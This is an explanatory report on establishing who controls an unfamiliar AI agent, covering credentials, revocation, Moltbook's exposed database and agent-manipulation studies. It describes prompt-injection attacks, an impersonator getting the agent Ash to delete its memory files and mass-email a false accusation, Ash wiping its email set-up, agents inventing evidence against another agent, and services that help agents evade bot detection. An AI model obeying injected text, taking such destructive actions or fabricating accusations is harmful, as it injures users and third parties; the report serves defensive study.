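# Establishing who controls an unfamiliar AI agent before interacting with it

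## Agents, their principals and unfamiliar counterparties

AI agents are software that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching websites, sending messages or placing orders, without a person approving each step. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to interpret instructions and write replies. Companies and consumers have begun to let agents buy, book and negotiate for them, and some of those agents deal with other people's agents over the open internet. Each agent is then the other's counterparty. A human buyer who gets an offer from an unknown firm can look the firm up, telephone it or ask a colleague. A buyer's agent needs some equivalent before it sends money or confidential data to an unfamiliar agent, and an obvious thing to establish is who controls that agent. The first difficulty is deciding what "controls" means,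 since one party may build an agent, another run it, another give it its task and yet another hijack it.

### The parties behind one agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Australia's Gradient Institute, defines an agent as a system that works in a loop, repeatedly planning how to make progress on a task, acting with its tools and observing the outcome. The study does not count a program that summarises a contract and then stops, because it has no such loop. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online login), instead stresses that an agent makes its decisions while the model is running, whereas traditional software follows rules that a programmer wrote beforehand. Reading all of an agent's code is therefore not enough to predict what it will do next,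 which is one reason to care about the people behind it.

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal. AI agents also act for others. But according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the technical definition does not require them to be legal persons, and they act without the identity and enforcement mechanisms that the law of agency developed for human agents. If an AI agent takes a payment and delivers nothing, the victim has to find a person or company to pursue.

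Suppose a company has an agent that restocks its office equipment. An unfamiliar agent, acting in the name of a wholesaler the company does not know, offers a batch of laptops for $10,000, payable in advance. The usual supplier charges $10,200 for the same machines. The order would save $200 but risk the whole $10,000, so it makes sense only if fraud is quite unlikely.

That supplier's agent may involve four different parties. The *developer* is the AI laboratory that trained the model; it shaped what the model can do and probably doesn't know of the wholesaler. The *operator* is a sales-software company that runs the agent on its own servers for this wholesaler and perhaps several hundred other merchants. The *principal* is the wholesaler, on whose behalf the agent sells. The *controller* is whoever actually directs the agent and could change or stop it. Normally this is the wholesaler or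 the software company. But an attacker can hide instructions in text the agent reads from outsiders, a technique called prompt injection. If a fake customer enquiry makes the agent change the bank account it quotes to every buyer, the attacker is the controller.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes the developer as a third person in a relationship that used to have two, with the agent working within nested instructions from two or more actors. If the agent is hosted, the operator's standing instructions add another layer. Writers sometimes conflate these roles. The glossary by Reid and colleagues, for instance, defines a counterparty agent as one "operated by a different principal", which is accurate for a firm that runs its own agent but misleading for the wholesaler, who does not operate one.

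*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) allows for artificial principals as well as human ones, because one agent can hand part of its work to another. For a payment, though, the principal that matters is the person or organisation at the top of the chain of delegation, who can own the money and be obliged to deliver the laptops.

### Three tiers of shared governance

How much an unknown controller matters depends on what other governance the two sides share. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

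Under *singular governance*, one organisation deploys every agent. For example, a company's help-desk agent may pass a request to the same company's account-management agent. The company trusts both agents because it knows where they came from, and it can inspect, correct or switch off either one.

Under *federated governance*, several organisations put agents into a shared environment and accept common rules. If the laptop offer arrives inside an online marketplace of this kind, the buyer still cannot inspect the seller's agent, but the marketplace has vetted the seller and runs a dispute process.

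In *open environments*, agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority, and nobody vouches for the wholesaler. Reid and colleagues describe the default stance here as distrust, so any trust between principals has to come from verification.

In their account, an organisation's tier depends on where it decides to deploy its agents, not on how capable those agents are. This is slightly too simple, because their own list of failures includes "substrate escape", in which an agent leaves a governed environment while it is running, for example by following a web link from the counterparty. The marketplace seller's agent might send the buyer's agent a link to "our faster checkout page". If the buyer's agent follows it, the company enters the open tier without anyone there having decided to.

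Schroeder de Witt draws a related distinction between closed, cooperative systems and open ones where agents have mixed motives. But agents with different motives can still be governed by the same rules, as when a buyer and seller in a well-run marketplace want different prices. Those rules matter more than motives for establishing who is on the other side.

Deals like the laptop order are probably still uncommon. Reid and colleagues consulted Australian and other industry representatives in mid-2026 and found that firms seldom deliberately connect agents to one another, and that public-facing agents mostly do narrow jobs such as answering customer queries. Consumers have moved faster than firms. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents released in January 2026, lets people's personal agents check in for flights and work through customer-service systems on the open web, without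 a list of acceptable counterparties set in advance.

### What counterparty opacity covers

The Gradient Institute calls the buyer's problem *counterparty opacity*. Reid and colleagues define it as the inability to establish a counterparty's incentives, capability and behaviour in advance, and they expect it wherever no mediating authority vouches for newcomers. In the laptop purchase, incentives are whether the seller gains more by delivering or by taking the money and not delivering. Capability includes whether the seller has laptops to ship and an agent that can process the order correctly, and behaviour is what the seller then does.

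That definition omits the controller's identity, but the study's glossary includes it in a list of identity, capability, conventions and intent. The government's summary of the study, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), directly links opacity to agents' inability to establish who controls an unfamiliar counterparty.

The narrower wording, which leaves out identity, seems the better guide to what the buyer needs. A name helps because it gives the buyer a track record to check and someone to sue, both of which bear on incentives. But a long-established, identifiable wholesaler on the edge of bankruptcy may never ship the laptops, and an honest, solvent one may run an agent that misreads the order. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) adds that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so proof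 of what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. Knowing who controls an agent removes only part of the opacity, though removing that part is often valuable.

### Four questions about one message

When an agent sends a message, "Who is this?" can mean at least four things: which software sent it, who operates that software, whom the agent acts for, and who is steering it now. The table lists the answers for the laptop offer if the offer is genuine, if an attacker has hijacked the wholesaler's agent, and if a fraudster is running a copy of the same sales software under the wholesaler's name.

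| Question | Genuine offer | Hijacked agent | Impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which software sent this? | The sales agent | The same sales agent | A copy of the sales agent |
| Who operates it? | The sales-software company | The sales-software company | The fraudster, on a rented server |
| For whom does it act? | The wholesaler | The wholesaler, on paper | The fraudster |
| Who is steering it now? | The wholesaler | The attacker | The fraudster |

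All three offers would pass a check on the software alone. Otsuka and colleagues explain that two deployments of one model share a single identity at the level of the model, however differently they behave, because anyone who holds the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) can run another copy. The name an agent gives itself is even weaker evidence of who controls it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with an invented case set in 2030, in which a swarm of agents trying to speed up a home internet connection ends up using a defence contractor's network. The agent that authorised one of the connections had identified itself by product name and build number, but nobody claims it as theirs.

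If the buyer knows which company the wholesaler uses, identifying the agent's operator rules out the impostor. It does not distinguish the wholesaler from that company's other customers, any of whom might be a thief. South therefore separates authenticating the agent's software from authenticating the user who delegated the task. He also describes the reverse problem, where a service can identify the user but cannot tell that an agent is involved, because many agents act through their user's own account.

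A third party that has identified an agent's principal still needs to know what the principal allowed. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) lists three things a third party should be able to verify: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that the agent has permission for the particular action. For example, a wholesaler might have authorised its agent to answer stock enquiries but forbidden it to take prepayment. For some agents, the question of who the principal is has no useful answer. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives the examples of an agent that keeps running after its owner dies and one whose owner hides behind an anonymous company.

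The genuine offer and the hijacked one differ in the last row of the table, which is the hardest to observe from outside. Otsuka and colleagues note that an attacker can inject instructions, steal credentials or abuse the agent's tools without changing the underlying model. They make a similar point about workload identity, a form of certificate that shows which running process, on which machine, is communicating. It authenticates the container but not what is inside it. The hijacked sales agent runs in the right process on the right server, with the wholesaler's authority, but quotes the attacker's bank account.

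The engineer Songbo Bu (2026) asks designers of agent protocols to list each security claim separately, with the party that verifies it and what must happen if the check fails. Bu's paper, *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols*, is an individual proposal with no standing as an internet standard. According to Bu, a valid identifier for an organisation does not prove that a particular live agent is acting, and an unbroken session does not prove that anyone delegated authority. Bu adds that a combined result may not be stronger than the verified claims that went into it.

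Which answer someone needs depends on their purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) addresses the needs of investigators, who must determine after some harm which system was responsible and under whose authority it acted. Arbel and colleagues call the link between an AI's action and a human principal "thin" identity, and compare it to the rules that require banks to know their customers. Establishing "thick" identity is much harder, because it means telling agents apart as lasting units with stable goals, so that the law could penalise the right one. The laptop buyer does not need thick identity. Before paying, it mainly needs to know who is steering the other agent, though it will also need to identify the principal if the laptops never arrive.

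### Signatures, credentials and revocation

Many of the available checks rely on public-key signatures. A program generates a linked pair of numbers, a private key that its owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The sender's software uses the private key and the message to compute a short string, the signature. Anyone with the public key can test whether the signature fits the message. The test fails if someone alters even a single digit of a bank account number in the message, and without the private key nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes.

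A valid signature therefore shows that something with access to the private key signed exactly these words. It does not show whose key it is, whether the words are true, or when the sender signed them. A fraudster could record last month's signed offer and send it again. Protocols guard against this by having the receiver issue a fresh random number for the sender to include and sign. Bu calls this protection "wire freshness".

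To connect a key with a name, the buyer needs a *credential*, a signed statement by an issuer about a person, organisation or agent. A business register might sign the statement "this public key belongs to the wholesaler". The buyer's agent checks the register's signature on the credential, then checks that the sender can sign with the matching private key. Anyone can generate a pair of keys and claim to be a business register, so the buyer must already have reason to trust the issuer and to believe it examined the applicant carefully. In Bu's terms, a signed assertion remains an assertion until the verifier examines evidence that establishes the asserted property. The technical standards for such credentials are mature, according to Reid and colleagues, but agents have no widely trusted issuer yet.

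An issuer can also withdraw a credential before its expiry date, for example because a thief has the private key or the agent has lost its authority. This is called *revocation*. The signature on a revoked credential still passes the test, so the verifier has to check separately whether the credential is still in force.

Reid and colleagues use an invented case to show how an out-of-date permission can do damage without any forgery. A company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, someone notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it in the company's system. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes the deal above the new limit. A second check just before the commitment would have caught the error. The company now has to rely on the marketplace's dispute process, which it would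 not have in an open environment.

Open environments also make revocation harder. No central provider stays in contact with everyone who might check a credential, so an issuer cannot reliably tell them all that it has withdrawn one. Current decentralised systems work around this by frequently reissuing short-lived credentials, which Reid and colleagues consider a poor fit for long-running agents. Even prompt revocation depends on someone noticing a problem. If an attacker's text has redirected the wholesaler's agent, the agent can sign the attacker's bank details with the wholesaler's key, and the credential stays valid until the wholesaler or a defrauded customer finds out.

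## Why the party behind an agent is often hidden

Credentials and revocation help only with agents that have a credential, and few do. Several unrelated causes hide the party behind an agent, and they don't all hide the same information. One agent may pass for a human visitor, while another gives its product name but not who it is acting for. Much of this is an unintended result of how the web works, but some parties prefer to stay hidden, and better protocols will do little to reveal them.

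### Self-declared names

A program that requests a web page usually sends a *user-agent string*, a short line of text naming the browser or bot. Whoever writes the program chooses the text, so a fraudster can label a script as Chrome or as a well-known agent. A site can detect a false agent name by checking whether the request came from one of the real operator's network addresses, but only if that operator publishes a list of them.

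*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 prominent agents and found that only 7 publish stable user-agent strings and address ranges. Six use Chrome-like strings and home or local network addresses, so their traffic resembles a person's browsing. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signs each request so that a site can check it against a published key. OpenAI's Atlas browser, which can also act for the user, sends an ordinary Chrome string and no public signature, according to Sill's *Identifying agents*, a software vendor's documentation.

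For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. This does not establish that those agents hide what they are, because the researchers relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, up to the end of 2025, and did not test how the agents behave. Business platforms generally leave disclosure to the customer who deploys the agent. The Chrome-like strings may also be partly unintentional, because a browser built on Chrome's open-source code sends one unless its maker changes it.

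### Many users behind one agent

An agent can identify itself and still hide its user. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, illustrates this in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) with Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* describes two problems with this arrangement. If a purchase is disputed, the shop cannot prove which client authorised it, because it dealt only with Ezra. If a bank notices that one client is guessing passwords through her, it can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three as well.

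Websites used to recognise a returning customer partly by their device, network address and browser. An agent hosted in the cloud replaces all three with its operator's, so many customers can look like one visitor. ChatGPT Agent, for example, works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts. Its signature proves that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but a shop can't use it to identify which of the agent's users placed an order.

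Older intermediaries such as VPNs, which route a person's traffic through someone else's server, have a similar effect. A site could block them and ask visitors to switch them off. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, quotes Cloudflare's view that this stops working once most traffic comes from agents, though it doesn't say when that might happen.

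Consumer products made the problem more pressing in autumn 2026. Cloudflare's examples are Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, personal agents that carry out a user's instructions on a cloud computer or browser. Companies usually run such agents as hosted services, which puts them in Ezra's position. Biometric Update reports that millions of consumers adopted personal agents in the weeks before Cloudflare's post of 5 November, but gives no count for either product.

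In all these cases, the missing information exists, but the site doesn't receive it. Ezra knows which client sent her to the shop, and an operator presumably knows which account started each task.

### Agents inside a person's own account

Agents that run in the user's own browser create the opposite problem, since the site can identify the user but may not detect the agent. After someone logs in, the site gives the browser a cookie, a token that the browser returns with every later request. An agent working in that browser sends the same cookie from the same device and IP address, so its activity looks to the site like the account holder's usual shopping.

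Perplexity's Comet is a browser of this kind, and Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. The account Comet uses is also a poor guide to who is in charge. According to Staufer and colleagues, users cannot easily intervene once Comet has started a task, and in 2025 security researchers found several ways to give it commands through the text of a malicious web page. A shop could therefore receive an order that the account holder never wanted, sent from their own account and laptop.

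Stricter identity checks at sign-up would not fix this. Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World ID credential, argued in a joint session with Cloudflare that identity checks confirm control of an account, which is the wrong test when an agent may be using it. Sada is promoting a competing product, but the Comet example supports his argument.

### Chains of agents and suppliers

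Suppose the wholesaler's sales agent asks a freight company's agent to arrange delivery of the laptops, and that agent passes the paperwork to a customs broker's agent. The broker's agent has dealt only with the freight company's agent. To learn that the job began with the wholesaler, it needs a record that survived both hand-offs. Reid and colleagues note that, depending on how the logging works, investigators may have to reconstruct such a chain afterwards. When the chain spans several companies, each holds its own logs and may have commercial reasons not to share them.

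This cause probably matters less today than the others. The chains that Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 mostly stayed within one system. For example, coding agents start worker agents for sub-tasks, and a customer-service agent may route a query to a specialist agent. The specialist agent also receives the original context, so little information is lost. Only 6 of the 30 agents in the Index support Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, and all 6 are business platforms.

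Several companies can share responsibility for a single agent. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets a business create an agent by filling in a template. HubSpot runs the platform, OpenAI supplies the model and the business decides what the agent is for. Staufer and colleagues observe that the platform's operator cannot anticipate every use and the business cannot inspect the model's behaviour. Someone who receives a harmful message from such an agent may have to ask three companies about it, none of which knows everything about how the agent works.

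### Agents that people run themselves

A self-hosted agent may have no company behind it that can say who controls it. OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine, so no company holds a customer record or can suspend a customer who misbehaves. Cloudflare wants operators to act against abusive users when a site reports them, but OpenClaw's operator and the abusive user may be the same person. Cloudflare's post deals mainly with remotely hosted agents and treats local ones separately.

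The owner's instructions are also hidden. On Moltbook, a social network for agents that many OpenClaw users joined, owners write text files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, according to *When Agents Talk* (2026). *Behind the Prompt* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot read these settings. If an agent posts a scam, a reader can't tell whether its owner told it to.

### What Moltbook's database revealed

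Moltbook opened in January 2026 and soon claimed 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz then found a database key in the code the site sends to visitors' browsers. Moltbook had not set rules limiting which records the key could open, so Wiz could read the whole database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database held about as many agents as Moltbook claimed, but its "owners" table listed only roughly 17,000 people, or about 88 agents per owner. Wiz concluded that the network was largely humans operating fleets of bots.

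The count does not establish that conclusion. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) explains that registering an agent took one call to the site's servers with no login, and that a human verified the agent afterwards by email and a post on X. Registration had no rate limit, so a short script could add any number of agents that nobody ever claimed. Wiz does not say how many of the 1.5 million agents were unclaimed. The average of 88 agents per owner includes them all, so most owners could have had only one.

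Later data suggest the fleets are smaller. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that about 185,000 agents, some 12% of those registered, posted or commented during its study period. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) identified 18,651 owner accounts and covered 22,020 agents in its initial observation period. If those accounts own those agents, the average is about 1.2 agents per owner.

Different owner accounts may belong to the same person. *The Moltbook Illusion* found that 30.9% of the owners' X accounts had no followers, which suggests that someone created them to serve as owner accounts. It also placed 31% of the agents in groups with near-identical names, the largest with 167 members. The computer scientist John Douceur showed in 2002 that, without a central authority vouching for identities, one party can generally pose as many.

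We cannot tell from the figure of 17,000 how many people were behind Moltbook. Either some owners ran very large fleets or most registered agents had no owner on record. The second seems more likely, but either would be a concern for someone dealing with one of those agents.

An agent's Moltbook account also did not show that an AI was using it. Wiz found that a human could post as an "agent" with a simple web request. *When Agents Talk* describes people bypassing the site's verification to run spam and prompt-injection campaigns. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which collected data on 175,036 agents, could not determine whether any given agent was autonomous, directed by a human or simply operated by one. The exposed database also held every agent's access token, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes as effectively the agent's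 proof of identity. Until Moltbook fixed the exposure, anyone who found it could have posted as any agent.

Moltbook itself also had some control. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe how an OpenClaw agent that joined fetched a file of instructions from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and carried them out. When Moltbook redesigned that file in March, the number of daily posts halved. Even a perfect register of owners would not have revealed this influence.

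### No commonly accepted issuer

Web browsers come with a list of authorities whose certificates they accept for websites. Agents have no such list, so an honest wholesaler that wants to prove its identity has to guess which credential a new buyer will recognise.

Cloudflare offers names, such as research.example.cloudflare.pay, that link an agent to an account holder. Participation is optional for both agents and businesses, according to Verdict's *Cloudflare launches identity and payment tools for AI agent activity*. Cloudflare also keeps a directory of known bots and agents, which has more than 800 entries and grows by about 50 a week. The blog Agent Community objects that one company curates the list of trusted agents and that applicants must reach a minimum volume of traffic. A small wholesaler's agent might therefore never qualify, even if it is trustworthy.

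In November 2026, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity announced a coalition to take the problem to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. Rijo reports that the coalition has not named its members, and Biometric Update found no timetable. Both founders have their own identity products, which may make competitors less willing to accept a common issuer.

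### The incentive to hide

An agent that declares itself is easy to block. Sada says many sites, including Amazon and JPMorgan Chase, have blocked agents. PPC Land, using data from the bot-detection company HUMAN Security, reported that blocking rates were still rising in May 2026.

In a hypothetical case, an operator earns $1 for each errand its agent completes. The agent gets through at 60 sites out of 100 if it declares itself and at 90 if it passes for a human, so declaring it costs the operator $30 per hundred errands. To remove the incentive to hide, sites would have to treat declared agents better, or disguise would have to carry an expected penalty of more than $30 per hundred errands. A site that blocks only declared agents increases that incentive.

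Some companies have responded by helping agents avoid bot detection. Browser Use, an agent in the Index, advertises that it gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". Browserbase's *Showing up on the web with agent identity* describes how customers' tasks fail when bot protection interferes, and says that the company used to present its remedy as "stealth". Browserbase now works with Cloudflare on signed identity, so being recognised presumably now helps agents on at least some sites. Bryan Becker, who wrote Cloudflare's post, warns that if sites block agents that follow the rules, users will switch to ones that don't.

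The operator also has little to gain from revealing its users. Asking users to confirm who they are makes the service less convenient, and the shop bears most of the cost of a disputed order. An operator could therefore fail to tell the shop who Ezra's clients are without meaning to deceive it.

### How much agent traffic there is

Nobody has a reliable count of hidden agents. Cloudflare has said that bots make up just over half of internet traffic, and its chief executive gave a figure of 57.5% of web traffic in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Cloudflare Builds a Browser Only AI Agents Can Use*. These figures include search-engine crawlers, price scrapers and other automated visitors, so the share from agents that Cloudflare can detect is lower, probably much lower.

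HUMAN Security estimated that agent traffic grew by nearly 8,000% in a year, according to IBTimes UK, but *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reports from the company's 2025 data that agents remained a tiny percentage of total traffic. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) reports a further 27% rise in August 2026. The company sells tools for managing bots and benefits if customers think there are many.

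All these figures leave out disguised agents. Fortune (2026) explains that detection systems count only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known signature. They count an agent that successfully imitates a person as a person.

Surveys give much higher numbers, but vendors commissioned them too. SEON, which sells fraud prevention, found that 68% of 2,026 American adults use an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week. Some respondents may well have been thinking of ordinary chatbots. In the same poll, 43% doubted they could tell whether an agent's request was legitimate.

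### Accidental and deliberate opacity

Better protocols could remove much of this opacity. A hosted agent could give each site a stable code for each user without revealing the user's name. The bank could then block the client who uses Ezra to guess passwords and still serve her other clients. Cloudflare already has a tool in early access that lets a site block one account behind a shared agent. Someone running OpenClaw at home could also present a credential, if there were an issuer that counterparties accepted.

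None of these methods work on a party that wants to stay hidden. An impostor will give no name or somebody else's. But secrecy can also be innocent. A company may want to compare suppliers' prices without revealing its plans, and a patient may want to research an illness privately. PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot* quotes Cloudflare's view that an AI assistant booking concert tickets and a human doing so "both need anonymity". Cloudflare's identity service accordingly lets users remain pseudonymous (Fortune, 2026).

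Protocols that make identification easy would still change what a buyer can infer from a refusal. Suppose 50 of 1,000 unfamiliar sellers' agents are fraudulent and never identify themselves. If 850 honest agents don't either, because it is too much trouble, then 50 of the 900 unidentified agents are frauds, or about 6%. If identification becomes easy and only 100 honest agents still decline, the share rises to 50 in 150, or a third. A refusal is then stronger evidence of fraud, provided fraudsters cannot easily get credentials. Honest sellers who decline for privacy also look six times as suspicious, although their behavior hasn't changed.

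## How an unknown controller worsens manipulation and unsafe interaction

A buyer's agent that refuses every unidentified seller avoids the fraudulent ones but also loses the honest ones, so some agents will deal with strangers. Fraud, manipulation and careless errors also happen between parties who know each other well, so the question is how much worse they get when one side doesn't know who controls the other.

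To measure how much an unknown controller worsens manipulation, an experimenter would send the same message to the same agent many times and change only what the agent knows about who controls the sender. Suppose an offer of cheap laptops persuades a buyer's agent in 40 of 100 trials when it doesn't know who controls the sender, and in 25 of 100 when it does. Not knowing the controller then accounts for 15 of the 40 successes. A test run only with the controller hidden can't measure this effect, because the attack might have succeeded anyway.

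### One impostor in two channels

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reports a rough version of this comparison. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using and trying to break a small group of OpenClaw agents. Each agent ran on its own cloud machine and had an owner, an email account, memory files and access to the chat service Discord. The team let people other than the owner message the agents directly, which OpenClaw's security advice warns against, so the results come from an unusually loose set-up.

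One researcher asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Discord gives each account an ID that stays the same when the display name changes. Ash noticed that the researcher's ID didn't match Chris's and refused again.

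The researcher then opened a new private channel, still under the name "Chris". Ash could not access the earlier conversation there, and it accepted the name and the tone of the messages as proof of ownership. It deleted the files holding its memory, tool settings and character on the researcher's instructions. The researcher was also able to rename Ash and reassign administrative access to it.

The agent, the impostor and the false name were the same in both channels, which makes this better evidence about opacity than most attack demonstrations. But in the new channel Ash lacked both an earlier ID to compare with and its record of this person's suspicious requests. Either loss could explain why Ash gave in. The impersonation was also a single success, after several researchers had tried to pass as an owner and failed. Shapira and colleagues wanted to establish that such failures can happen,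 and did not estimate how often they do.

One suggested fix is to write the owner's Discord ID into the agent's standing instructions, so that the agent can compare it with the sender's ID in any channel. This would probably have stopped the person impersonating Chris, but it would not help an agent that receives messages over many services, some of which supply no stable ID.

The same trick later affected people outside the conversation. A researcher posing as Chris made up an emergency, telling Ash that a named person was trying to harm him, and asked it to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed everyone on its mailing list and others. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but its account there was suspended for unrelated reasons. Within minutes, several participants in the study were asking about the message. They had received an urgent warning from an agent they knew,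 and nothing in it showed that someone other than the agent's owner had ordered it.

### Claims from a speaker who may profit

People usually discount a claim if the speaker gains from being believed. A listener who doesn't know who is speaking can't tell how much to discount.

Suppose an unfamiliar agent tells the laptop buyer that its usual supplier's warehouse has flooded. Before the message, the buyer puts the chance of a flood at 5%. A freight company with nothing to sell would report a real flood 90% of the time and a false one 1% of the time. A rival wholesaler would also report a real flood 90% of the time, but would invent one 60% of the time to win the order. If the freight company controls the agent, then by Bayes' rule the chance of a flood is 0.05 × 0.9 divided by (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 83%.

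| Who sent the warning | Chance of sending it if there is a flood | Chance of sending it if there is none | Chance of a flood, given the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight company | 90% | 1% | 83% |
| Rival wholesaler | 90% | 60% | 7% |
| Unknown, either equally likely | 90% | 30.5% | 13% |

A buyer's agent that reasons this way is not easily fooled by an anonymous message. The main harm is that it learns less from an honest warning, which raises its estimate only to 13% instead of 83%. A more credulous agent could be manipulated, because it would treat every warning as if it came from the freight company and cancel its order whenever a rival invented a flood.

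Telling the careless agent who is speaking helps only if the agent then discounts the speaker's claim. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on whether agents do. It simulates a market in which customers' agents search for a restaurant or a building contractor, see a short description of each business, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for an order.

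To test manipulation, the researchers gave a business one of six kinds of description. One was honest. Three used familiar sales tricks: fake credentials such as a mention in the Michelin guide, invented reviews and customer numbers, or a warning about food poisoning at nearby restaurants. The other two were prompt injections, one disguised as a system instruction to always choose this business and the other as an emergency alert that its rivals were under investigation or had closed because of an E. coli outbreak. The researchers then counted how many of three possible payments went to the manipulative business.

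For GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average usually stayed below one. Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to any of the tactics, while Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the emergency alert. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the manipulator, and the two open models also paid more to businesses with fake credentials or reviews. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may overstate how easily current agents are manipulated.

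This experiment does not isolate the effect of opacity, because the researchers varied what the business claimed but not what the customer's agent knew about the business. In every condition, the agent knew that the description came from a business that wanted its money. The results do suggest that knowing a speaker's interest gives a weak model little protection. If the agent had known exactly which restaurant it was dealing with, it might have been able to look up the Michelin claim, but the simulation gave agents no outside source to consult.

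Prompt injection can work even when an agent correctly identifies who is speaking. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026) explain in *Security of OpenClaw Agents* that an agent reads web pages, emails and tool outputs into the same context as its instructions, and may fail to tell them apart. The customer's agent knows which restaurant supplied the description, but treats one passage in it as an order from the market's operator. Verifying the restaurant's identity would not prevent this.

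### Mistakes that look like attacks

Suppose the wholesaler's agent sends an invoice with the wrong bank account number. If this is a mistake, the buyer should ask for a corrected invoice. If it is fraud, the buyer should stop replying, keep the evidence and perhaps warn others. A buyer who takes fraud for carelessness gives the fraudster another chance to get the money. Wrongly treating a careless seller as a fraudster loses the buyer a supplier and may ruin the seller's reputation.

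A buyer that knows a wholesaler controls the agent can call the wholesaler to ask about a message. It would do this even if it trusted the wholesaler completely, since someone might have hijacked the agent. If the buyer doesn't know who controls the agent, it can judge only by the message, which an attacker can make look like an honest mistake.

Several incidents in *Agents of Chaos* show how easily an observer can get this wrong. In one, a researcher told the agent Ash a made-up password in confidence and later pressed the agent to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its entire local email set-up, though the email survived on the provider's server. After Ash described the episode on Moltbook, another agent put it on a list of "arrests" for credential theft, saying it had accessed and deleted confidential information without authorisation. In fact,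 the secret's owner had asked for the deletion and had twice approved the drastic method. The accusing agent might have known this if it could see whose request Ash was carrying out, although it might have misread the situation even with all the facts.

Humans made similar errors. The owner of two agents saw them replying to each other endlessly, assumed they were stuck in a loop, and took one of them down. It later turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep the conversation going. The owner mistook ordinary use for a malfunction because he knew whose agents they were but not who was steering them at that moment.

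The opposite mistake is to dismiss an honest message as an attack. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, from a personal address and claimed to be their owner, Andy. The email said that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts, and asked the agents to ignore him. Both agents correctly called this social engineering and refused. But they then checked by asking Andy's Discord account whether it was really Andy, and an impostor would also have said yes. The agents were also reassured by each other's agreement, although both relied on the same Discord ID. They would therefore have refused a real owner who had lost his accounts.

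None of these incidents has a comparison case in which the observer knew more, so they show only that the confusion happens. Comparing them with each other is also risky because Doug and Mira, which resisted, ran on Claude Opus 4.6, while Ash ran on Kimi K2.5.

### Penalties that miss the controller

Someone who cheats under their own name risks a lawsuit or a bad reputation. If nobody can trace an agent to its controller, the controller can largely ignore both risks. Suppose a fraudster would keep a buyer's $10,000 even if traced, but would then have to pay a $50,000 penalty. A fraudster who cared only about expected profit would go ahead unless the chance of being traced was above 20%. If that chance were 1%, the penalty would have to exceed $1 million to deter them, so harsher punishment is a poor substitute for being able to find the offender.

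Penalties can also fall on the wrong party. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents, each representing a human, posted on a forum, sent private messages and traded goods. The agents voted on each other's posts, and an agent with a low score lost access to some tools.

In one test, an attacker called Alice got another person's agent, Bob, to post a false claim that a third agent, Charlie, was behaving suspiciously. Alice then nudged a few other agents to support the post. It drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and Bob wrote 108 of them. Some agents invented supporting details, such as Charlie "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

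Bob's owner had neither written nor approved the accusation, and nothing in the activity connected it to Alice. The reputation system accurately recorded which account posted what, but this didn't reliably show who was responsible. The system could have penalized Bob for lying or Charlie for the invented offence, but it had no way to penalize Alice.

Microsoft Research reports no comparison in which the other agents knew that Alice was behind the post. My guess is that knowing this would help, because the original claim had little support except Bob's good standing.

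 It might not have been enough, since some agents were also fabricating evidence of their own.

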